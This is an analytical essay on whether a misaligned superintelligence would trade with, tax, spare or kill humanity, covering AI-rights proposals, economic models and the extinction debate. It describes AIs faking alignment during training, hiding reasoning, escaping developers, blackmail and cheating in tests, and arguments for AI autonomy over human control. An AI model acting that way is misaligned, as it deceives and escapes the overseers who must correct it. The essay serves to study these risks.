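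Each side also decides again before every trade whether to attack. An AI that has made 1,667 trades can still attack before the next one, and only future trades give it a reason not to.

In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and give each side an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40% would be better for both.

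They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Countries that depend on each other economically are generally less likely to go to war. But none of these groups could expect to easily wipe out the other and then do its work better, so the evidence applies best to AIs that aren't much stronger than people.

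To trade with a misaligned AI, people would need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and which is better than people at everything, including maintaining its own servers. Any chip it uses to steer a repair robot can't be used to find primes. It might therefore pay people to do the repairs, just as, in David Ricardo's theorem of comparative advantage, a country gains by importing goods it could make more efficiently itself.

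### How far rights would protect people

The proposal to give AIs rights is meant for AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but couldn't be sure of winning without heavy losses. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. For AIs that could defeat humanity with almost no losses, rights make no difference: "We are dead either way." Salib and Goldstein think that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to do this, with weapons that kill people before they can respond and leave the world's resources intact. People could also make an attack more harmful to the AIs themselves, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. Losing those chips would hurt AIs far more than people.

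Trade also fails if people use up the resource the AI is shortest of. An AI short of chips can trade people its spare food and electricity, but one short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Yudkowsky makes a similar point about sunlight.

War remains possible even when trade is worth more, because in the second table a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before AIs become dangerous, as a sign that humans intend to trade, which AIs could believe because humans would be giving something up. They would withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, because an AI that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber people. Once AIs own property, courts could fine them for breaking such rules.

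The rights could also backfire by delaying a war while an AI grows rich and spends its wealth on becoming strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein rely mainly on regulation to prevent this, along with investment in human defences. I find this the weakest part of the plan, because regulators would have to detect forbidden self-improvement by systems that may be cleverer than they are.

In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein agreed with other scholars that the best law would delay powerful AI agents until developers could make them reliably safe. They turned to AI rights because they doubted that such a ban would work worldwide.

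### Freedom as an alternative to control

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that people worried about AI safety underrate this approach. Many of them favour "AI control", which aims to stop AIs from gaining independence even if they are misaligned. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that legal freedoms would give AIs less reason to deceive us. He expects misaligned agents to appear well before any AI can take over the world. Their owners could shut them down or modify them at any time, so these agents would have strong reason to pretend to be aligned and look for ways to escape. As people watched them more closely, the AIs would get better at hiding. If the law let them pursue their goals openly, they could bargain instead.

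Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it turns to theft or fraud, it risks being switched off and getting no more paperclips, but if it can own property, it can earn money and buy them. He adds that these freedoms would do little harm if alignment proves easy, because an aligned AI could give its earnings away to people. He doesn't want to abandon control or grant every right an AI asks for. He also accepts that his argument fails for an AI that values stealing for its own sake.

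In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) later questioned the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be our main goal. This matters for judging his proposal because a future in which AIs hold most of the power could count as a success for him and a catastrophe for many alignment researchers.

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* compared the plan to ending burglary by handing burglars the money. The commenter argued that whatever the laws are, some AIs will gain by breaking them and will look for ways to do so in secret. Owning property would help the paperclip AI make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it also released a pandemic, since AIs don't get ill. Barnett replied that different preferences don't have to lead to conflict. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational opponents go to war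 when bargaining between them fails. Barnett thought that with the right laws, the vast majority of misaligned AIs would do better by cooperating.

The commenter imagined an AI that could expect to double its wealth if the people managing the other side of a contract died, even allowing for a 40% chance of getting caught. The AI couldn't openly bargain over this, because the offer would amount to extortion. The commenter added that hardly any of us spend time working out how to get away with murder, and that human societies depend on this more than we notice.

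Barnett's argument seems sound for crimes that are easy to detect and AIs that are easy to stop. But detecting secret crimes would require much the same surveillance of free AIs as of AIs under human control, so his plan may not end the arms race he wants to avoid.

Barnett's plan, like Salib and Goldstein's, works best while people have something to trade. Hanson argued in the 2008 debate that AIs would maintain property rights to keep peace among themselves. If they did, those rights would also protect people who have nothing left to sell.

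### When no law can restrain the AI

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks what would happen if the AI were too powerful for any human court to restrain. He assumes a superintelligence that wants resources and places no value on human welfare. In his example, it makes paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from the people who own it. He considers four cases that differ in the defences people have.

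In the first case, people can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity or keeping a deposit it paid as a guarantee of good behaviour. The AI would like to steal, but it would rather trade than be punished for theft. The threat works only if people would carry it out. If a theft costs them 10 and punishing it costs them 4, they will punish it, so the AI will trade. If punishing it costs 20, they will let it go, so the AI will steal. People would therefore tolerate some theft by AIs, much as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

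In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring territories. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". A patient AI will take only part of what people produce, so that they stay. This works only if some rival does take less, perhaps because it has less use for zinc, and if the AIs don't collude.

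In the third case, a single AI dominates and people have nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity, because he can tax whatever they produce. The AI can take a moderate amount every year, or it can take everything now and leave people with little reason to produce much in future.

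Let *S* be what the AI gains by taking everything once, *s* what it can take in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it can take every year if it leaves people enough to keep working. The discount factor *d* is now the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Taxing forever is worth

*T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *d*)

and taking everything is worth

*S* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + … = *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*)

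The AI prefers to tax if the first is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*, which rearranges to

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of taking everything. The left side is the present value of what it would lose next year if it took everything now.

If *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, the condition is 90*d* ≥ 70, so *d* must be at least 0.78.

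| Discount factor | Value of taxing | Value of taking everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 | Takes everything |
| 0.7 | 100 | 123 | Takes everything |
| 0.8 | 150 | 140 | Taxes |
| 0.9 | 300 | 190 | Taxes |

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But however long it expected to live, it would do better to take everything at once if it could invest what it seized at a return of more than about 29% a year, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.78. Capital in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios grows by at most 18% a year in the long run, which is slow enough for taxation to be the better choice. An AI that could double its resources every year would have a discount factor of 0.5 and would take everything.

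The result also depends on how much people have compared with what they produce. If the AI wants their land and the metal in their cities as well as their zinc, *S* might be 1,000 instead of 100, and *d* would have to be at least 0.98. If machines could replace the miners, *s* could be as large as *T*, and no amount of patience would help. Thompson assumes human work stays valuable to the AI because the AI has better uses for its own computing power.

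Thompson uses this case to warn alignment researchers who hope to build AIs that care only about the near future. They want this because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. But if one became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything for later.

A patient ruler might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate, if this encouraged people to produce more. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, where the AI would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raised output. People would survive, but the AI would have taken over by any definition.

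### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many other AIs have competing claims on them, so it has no future taxes to lose by taking everything. People's main defence is to produce only enough zinc for their own needs and refuse to make more unless the AI pays first, since it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

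The AI then compares the later delivery of zinc with what it could get by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. If the delivery is worth 50 when it arrives and looking elsewhere is worth 40 now, the AI pays in advance as long as it values the future delivery at 80% or more of its worth on arrival. Otherwise it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level. In Thompson's model people deliver the zinc as agreed, because the AI would seize what little they had if they didn't.

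Thompson's claim that people are worse off in this case than under the taxing AI doesn't match the model's payoffs, in which people who are paid in advance get the full benefit of trade, while people who pay taxes get nothing in return. A better reason for pessimism is that withholding future work protects only that work, not the land, buildings and minerals that people already have. Thompson also assumes that robbing people at subsistence level isn't worth the AI's trouble, which may be false if they live on top of something it wants.

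### The conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at the same time:

- People can't credibly punish the AI.
- They have nowhere to flee.
- The AI is too impatient to value what they would produce later.

If all three hold, he accepts that humanity "does not do well". If any one fails, he thinks people can avoid losing everything, though they may still live badly.

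Being able to flee protects people less than the list suggests. In the second case, an impatient AI takes everything before people leave, so they lose their property once and then live under a rival that takes less. In the model, the AI also has no reason to harm people except to get what they own or produce. An AI might instead want to kill people because they could build a rival to it, and then the value of what they would produce in the future might not matter much.

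Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could pay it to stop, if they could agree on terms and easily enforce them. He does not explain how to enforce such a deal against an AI too strong to punish.

Joshua Gans proposed a different restraint in 2018. As Thompson summarises it, an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips would have to delegate acquiring resources to other AIs. It would then face the same alignment problem that people faced when they built it, and might decide not to try to seize everything because it might be unable to control those AIs. This could protect people even if they had nothing to trade, but only until the AI learned to build helpers that reliably shared its goal. Thompson instead assumes that his superintelligence can control any AIs it employs.

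## The case that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone

In Thompson's scenario, a superintelligence leaves people alive because it wants the zinc they will mine next year. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a real superintelligence would not need people to mine for it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI in April 2022, "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), and they answer objections at length in an online supplement.

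The book's title leaves out some conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares mean a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and they don't claim complete certainty. In the supplement's *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an essay they wrote with four colleagues independently of the book, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments step in soon and forcefully.

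Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI that can carry out long and difficult projects will pursue goals.
2. Present training methods don't let developers choose those goals.
3. Almost none of the goals that could result are best achieved by keeping people alive.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Developers get no second attempt, because the first failure kills them along with everyone else.

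If all five are true, it makes no difference whether a company or an army builds the superintelligence, or how good its intentions are.

### Goals without feelings

MIRI illustrates what it means by a goal with Stockfish, the top chess program. Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one, and nothing the opponent does will make it stop trying to win. Long real-world projects also run into constant obstacles, so an AI must be just as persistent to complete them. Companies want such AIs and train for persistence, but a person who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal is also an obstacle.

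Sceptics point out that chatbots don't seem to want anything. MIRI replies that those chatbots were also bad at long projects, and that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned further ahead, was more persistent. In summer 2026, one of OpenAI's agents continued a break-in after noting that its task was impossible, which supports MIRI's reply.

Persistence alone may not be enough to support the argument. The chess engine Stockfish plays relentlessly until checkmate and then stops. An AI could be just as persistent in fixing a bug and then have no reason to acquire anything more. Only a goal that is never finished, or that reaches far into the future, gives an AI reason to want control of the whole planet. Many long-term problems have an end, though MIRI treats solving them as essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal.

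### Why developers can't choose the goals

Developers train a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. They don't write its goals into it, and nobody can yet read those goals from the numbers. Alignment researchers describe three ways this can go wrong.

The training signal may reward the wrong thing, as Acemoglu complains about training on user approval. If users give a chatbot a thumbs-up for flattery as readily as for real help, the company is partly training it to flatter. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this has already happened, and that the resulting drive to flatter does the most harm when the user is close to psychosis. Researchers call the problem of choosing the right target "outer alignment".

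Even with the right target, the system may learn a different goal that happens to match it during training. This is a failure of "inner alignment", which MIRI considers the more fundamental problem. If you train a robot to paint your barn red, it may come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or your approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, and you can't tell which one it learned until the robot has other options. The main real example is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. They acquired a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented sweets.

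Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares report an informal poll in which they asked people whether they would pay a dollar to have a million children born next year each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused. They equate the offer with having 21,739 children, but the correct figure is about 43,000, because a child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, not 46. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, and some people may have refused because they distrusted the "shady superbeing" making the offer.

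Finally, a system may behave well because it knows it is in training. If an AI has a goal its developers would disapprove of, and understands that they will retrain it if they find out, it has a reason to give the answers they hope for until they can no longer correct it. MIRI compares testing such a system to judging whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Punishing suspicious reasoning during training may also just teach the system to hide it.

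Today's models are mostly helpful, which is an obvious objection to this case. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training aims at pleasant behaviour, so that behaviour reveals little about what produces it. They look instead at unusual situations, in which models have cheated on coding tasks and, in artificial tests, resorted to blackmail. ChatGPT could explain why feeding someone's delusions is harmful, but it fed them anyway. I think this shows that an AI can know what people value without acting on it, but not that it cares about nothing people value.

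Christiano has objected that selective breeding is a fairer comparison for AI training than evolution, because breeders watch the animals and choose deliberately. Dogs bred this way turned out fond of people. MIRI prefers the example of a tiger trained not to eat its keeper, which has learned to fear the whip but doesn't care whether the keeper lives. Neither comparison covers an AI that becomes smarter than its trainers, because no dog or tiger has done that.

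### Why a strange goal leaves no room for people

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a claim they often hear, that an AI would keep people around because it valued something they provide, such as truth, beauty or art. They argue that keeping people would almost never be the most efficient way to get it. For example, an AI that loved symmetry could make far more symmetrical objects out of our atoms than it would get by protecting us, even though our bodies are symmetrical and we make symmetrical things such as car wheels. If it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources.

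Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the way people treat chickens. To get more eggs and meat, farmers bred some birds to lay faster and others to grow breasts so heavy that some can't walk. The example shows that being useful to someone doesn't guarantee a good life. But it's an odd example for a book about extinction, because chickens are now among the most numerous birds on Earth. The argument for extinction also requires the AI to find something better than people for every purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen, and point to the start-ups now trying to make beef without cows.

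MIRI describes three routes from such indifference to extinction.

People who built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and the first would have to compete with it. If the first could remove that risk with little effort, it probably would. Thompson's model leaves out this motive, which would be strongest early on, while people still had the chips and knowledge to build a rival.

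A misaligned superintelligence could use the matter and energy in people's bodies, food, water and air for another purpose. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a rough estimate, made from memory, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. On that estimate, living things are a poor source of energy, because perfectly efficient solar panels would gather as much in less than two weeks, and less efficient ones in a couple of months. The panels are a greater danger to people than being burned for energy, because crops need the same light.

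**Death as a side effect.** Factories that build more factories could make the Earth uninhabitable through waste and heat, even if the AI saw people as neither a threat nor a resource. MIRI thinks this could take only a few months. People now use energy at a rate of about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the sun. By a rough calculation, ten doublings would raise human energy use to about 40 watts per square metre, enough to warm the planet by around 10°C if the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion. This would take less than five months if industry doubled every two weeks, but twenty years if it doubled every two years, which would give people much longer to notice and respond.

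Soares's main concern is indifference. On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, he said that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." An AI that cared about people even slightly might build its factories elsewhere, and those who think we could survive a takeover rely heavily on that possibility.

### Who would win

MIRI asks us to picture a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times as fast as we do. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking each week. They would beat us for the same reason a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. They would avoid a fair fight by making themselves useful or staying hidden until they could win, and they could prepare many plans, only one of which would have to work.

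MIRI accepts that having to run experiments would slow a superintelligence down. A car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't make grocery shopping a hundred times faster, because you still have to walk around the shop. But a superintelligence could plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and it could work with very small machines or microorganisms, which allow quicker experiments.

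Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks this case rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. He had been sceptical of such scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and on 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers debates with an audience vote a spectator sport. He repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including the one in which an AI turns our bodies into paperclips. He also argued that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine.

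In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that he relies only on the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do it, and an OpenAI model just beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Alexander also cites studies of rats, primates and birds in which different mental abilities are correlated. He sees the same pattern across generations of AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

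Alexander is right that AI keeps getting more capable across the board, and Pinker has repeatedly underestimated it. But this doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiment. A model may improve at everything at once and still need years of trials to build a new kind of factory. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. So the outcome of a conflict depends partly on how far careful thought can replace trial and error, and nobody has measured that for the technologies that would matter most.

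AIs might not need to be much cleverer than people to defeat us. *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could outnumber us and command more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated against us. This argument doesn't depend on disputed claims about what superintelligence could do, but it assumes that a very large number of AIs would all take the same side.

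### One attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure. When an early steam engine failed, it broke or, at worst, killed its driver, and someone else could build a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into "Before", when an AI can't kill everyone, and "After", when it can. Developers need methods that will work in the second period, even though they can study failures only in the first.

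Developers could try to fool an AI in the laboratory into thinking it had a real chance to take over. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would help only if the AI's mind worked the same way once the chance was real. By then the AI may have changed a great deal, or built a successor that works differently. Developers would be relying on a theory of how AI minds change, with no safe way to test it.

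Christiano, quoted in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, objects that Yudkowsky confuses needing to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything from experiments and failures before it. Christiano expects to learn a lot from them. One reply, in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because at some point a failure kills whoever would have learned from it.

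Both points seem right to me. There will be a first time that an AI could take over, however slowly AI advances, and practice on weaker systems may still prepare us well for it. The size of the last step matters most. If each model differs only a little from the one before, methods that worked on the last fifty will probably work on the next. If AI systems redesign themselves within weeks, developers may have no similar model to learn from. Weaker AIs might also try to take over and fail, which would warn people. The break-ins of summer 2026 were milder warnings.

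### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turned these worries into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Alexander, a co-author, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes research on better algorithms 50% faster. By January 2027 Agent-2 has tripled the pace. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive on its own, it might be able to hack into servers and install copies of itself, but they can't tell whether it would want to. A month later, Chinese spies steal Agent-2.

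OpenBrain gives its models a written list of goals and principles and trains them to follow it, but nobody can check whether the training has worked. A model may be consistently honest, or honest only about things its testers can verify. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find evidence that a much more capable successor, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it while China is only months behind. The story has two endings, depending on what the committee decides.

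In the "race" ending, the committee carries on with only superficial fixes. Agent-4 builds successors that serve its goals but behave so well that alignment appears solved. The successors cure most diseases and end poverty. Eventually an AI called Consensus-1 covers the land with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 it kills the remaining people because they are in its way. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and then shuts it down. Outside experts help train a replacement whose reasoning people can read, which leads to an aligned superintelligence. People survive and grow rich, although a small group controls the AI.

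The endings diverge when the committee decides whether to stop, and it faces that decision only because researchers caught Agent-4. If Agent-4 had hidden its aims better, the committee would have had no particular reason to stop.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that they thought 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Pinker finds the ending absurd. I think the story is useful for showing how the steps could fit together, and how a committee of sensible people might take the fatal step. It can't show that the steps are likely, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely.

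Pinker also objects to Alexander's estimate that AI has a one in five to one in three chance of wiping us out. He calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), which is written in Rand's voice. Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous and want it regulated but not banned. Alexander's odds are far below MIRI's, so they were arguing more about whether extinction is a serious possibility than about whether it is nearly certain.

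### Whether the argument can be tested

Matthew Barnett, who favours giving AIs legal freedoms, wrote the critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it among the main criticisms of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The charge of unfalsifiability has some merit, because Yudkowsky and Soares count a model's bad behaviour as a sign of alien drives but say their theory predicted good behaviour too. Clara Collier makes a related complaint in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, which she says is full of "premises that aren't fully explained".

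MIRI answers that a complete test is possible only once, since it means giving a superintelligence a real chance to take over. The same is true of any confident claim that alignment will hold. But some of the premises can be partly tested. If researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, and kept finding the goals its developers had intended, that would cast serious doubt on the claim that developers can't choose an AI's goals. If agents cheated less as they grew more capable, even when they couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, that would also count against that claim.

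Some critics still suspect that the warnings are company hype. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. That explanation hardly fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide halt to the industry's main project. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

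The strength of the argument depends on how likely its five premises are to all be true. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* examines a similar argument and finds each premise reasonably likely but uncertain. If each of the five has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. To reach MIRI's 90%, each premise would need a probability of about 98%.

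## The case that people could survive an AI takeover

Some alignment researchers who fear an AI takeover don't expect it to kill everyone. The best known is Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He thinks AI systems could end up governing the world without sharing our values or caring much about us, and that most people might still be alive. He also distinguishes dying in a takeover from dying soon afterwards of something else. For example, AI could speed up weapons research, and people might survive the AI but die in a war fought with the new weapons.

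### Christiano's estimates in 2023

In 2023 Christiano published his best guesses about what would follow once AI was powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. They fit together like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people don't die within ten years | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die within ten years, for example in a war | 9% |
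| No takeover or mass death, but people ruin their future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The four bad outcomes add up to 46%, but mass death accounts for only 20 of those points. By "most people" Christiano meant more than half, so the 20% isn't an estimate of extinction. He warned that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. His 22% for a takeover assumed that people would try to prevent one. He put the chance that AI systems built by people would take over at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

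Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, described the route he then considered most likely. AI systems would first spread through the economy, running factories and data centres and writing most code. People could no longer follow the details, so AI systems would monitor one another and developers would train them on results. Suppose one system disables a server to hide an error, and its developers notice and give it a low reward. It might learn to stop misbehaving, or to prevent anyone from ever recording a low reward. Christiano did not know which was more likely. If many systems with similar training learned to prevent low rewards by any means, they could all act against people at once, including the systems meant to catch the others. If such problems were real, he expected clear experimental evidence of them beforehand.

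### His position in November 2026

Christiano opened his 2026 Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In a takeover, as he defined it, AI systems would be in charge on Earth, as people are now, and even a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

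In an interview with Patel (2026), Paul Christiano said he thought the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If only a superintelligence could take over, these figures imply that one built at full speed would have a more than 30% chance of doing so.

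The takeover Christiano now describes could start inside an AI company. AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, which speeds up progress. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, compares the next step to a much larger version of the Hugging Face break-in. A swarm of agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies then seize the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government. In Christiano's 2023 story, AI ran much of the economy before anything went wrong. He now thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to compete with.

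Christiano's estimate of the danger at full speed has changed less than his estimate of when it will come. His coin-flip estimate is close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover, though the conditions aren't quite the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano changed the timing partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

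Christiano told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most of them would die. Wells's subtitle restates this as "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim, because an AI accident could be more likely than heart disease, cancer or any other single cause and still have a chance well below half. Christiano said only that it was "reasonably likely many people would die" in a takeover, either during the transition or soon afterwards if people couldn't keep their environment habitable.

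Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down because its AI looked dangerous, a rival country could steal the AI or the methods and race ahead. Christiano thinks better security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board, and he admitted that few people share his view.

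Better security would not make the AI safe. Christiano thinks no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution while they improve themselves.

### Why an AI in control might keep people alive

An AI that had already taken over would lose very little by sparing people, and the main loss would be time. Building factories as fast as it could would wreck the climate, so to keep people alive it might have to build more slowly or somewhere else. It would then reach fewer galaxies, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some of them out of reach. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. He thought killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth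 of its eventual resources.

An AI might therefore spare people even if it cared about them only slightly. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that we spend far more than that on goals few of us put first, such as preserving the environment or respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be as messy as ours. He can think of many ways it might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, though it might also come to dislike us a little. One commenter suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, though it would see no reason to create any if there were none.

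An AI that cares slightly about people might still not give up a small share of its resources to spare them. Suppose it counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people is then as bad for it as losing 8 million stars. Several billion galaxies may be within reach, and a billionth of them would contain hundreds of billions of stars, so this AI would kill everyone to avoid a delay that lost it that share. Even a trillionth would contain hundreds of millions of stars, still far more than 8 million. Christiano's argument works better for an AI that gains less and less from each additional galaxy, as a billionaire gains little from another $100. Nobody knows which kind of preference training would produce.

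An AI that didn't care about people at all might still spare them as part of a deal with someone who did. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. More speculatively, it might engage in "acausal trade" with agents it can never meet, where each agent predicts what the other would want and acts on it, expecting the other to do the same. An AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who rewards AIs for being kind to the people they defeat. Christiano thinks such arguments are quite strong when sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources.

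These arguments require a long chain of guesses about aliens, simulations and an AI's theory of rational choice. Soares wrote that one version had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Another commenter thought that people relied on helpful aliens after giving up on solving the problem themselves. The prospect of help doesn't make alignment work less necessary, as Christiano would agree, but a small chance of a deal could still matter if the AI would give up very little by sparing people.

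### Why many people could still die

An AI's slight concern for people would not protect them while it was still fighting for control. An AI that wasn't much stronger than humanity might need to kill large numbers of people to be sure of winning, or threaten to do so and carry out the threat. After winning, it might kill survivors to prevent resistance. A vastly stronger AI could keep people under control with almost no effort, so a takeover by a weaker AI could cause more deaths. Failed attempts could also kill many people, especially if there were many rogue AIs and one of them stood to gain from a pandemic. But an AI might have reason to keep its human allies alive for a while.

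AIs also give up more by sparing people when they compete with one another. An AI without rivals loses little if protecting the Earth delays it by a few days. But if two AIs are racing for the same resources, the one that starts a few days earlier may get most of them, so neither may be able to risk the delay, even if both would like to protect the Earth. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. Soares did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought it would be easier for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

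Industrial expansion could kill people even without a race. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several ways this could happen. The AI might be too impatient to delay expansion by even a month. It might also care slightly about people but neglect to protect them, as human organisations often neglect goals that need few resources but fall outside their main work. An AI that did act on its concern might still boil the oceans and move people into shelters.

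### Greenblatt's estimate

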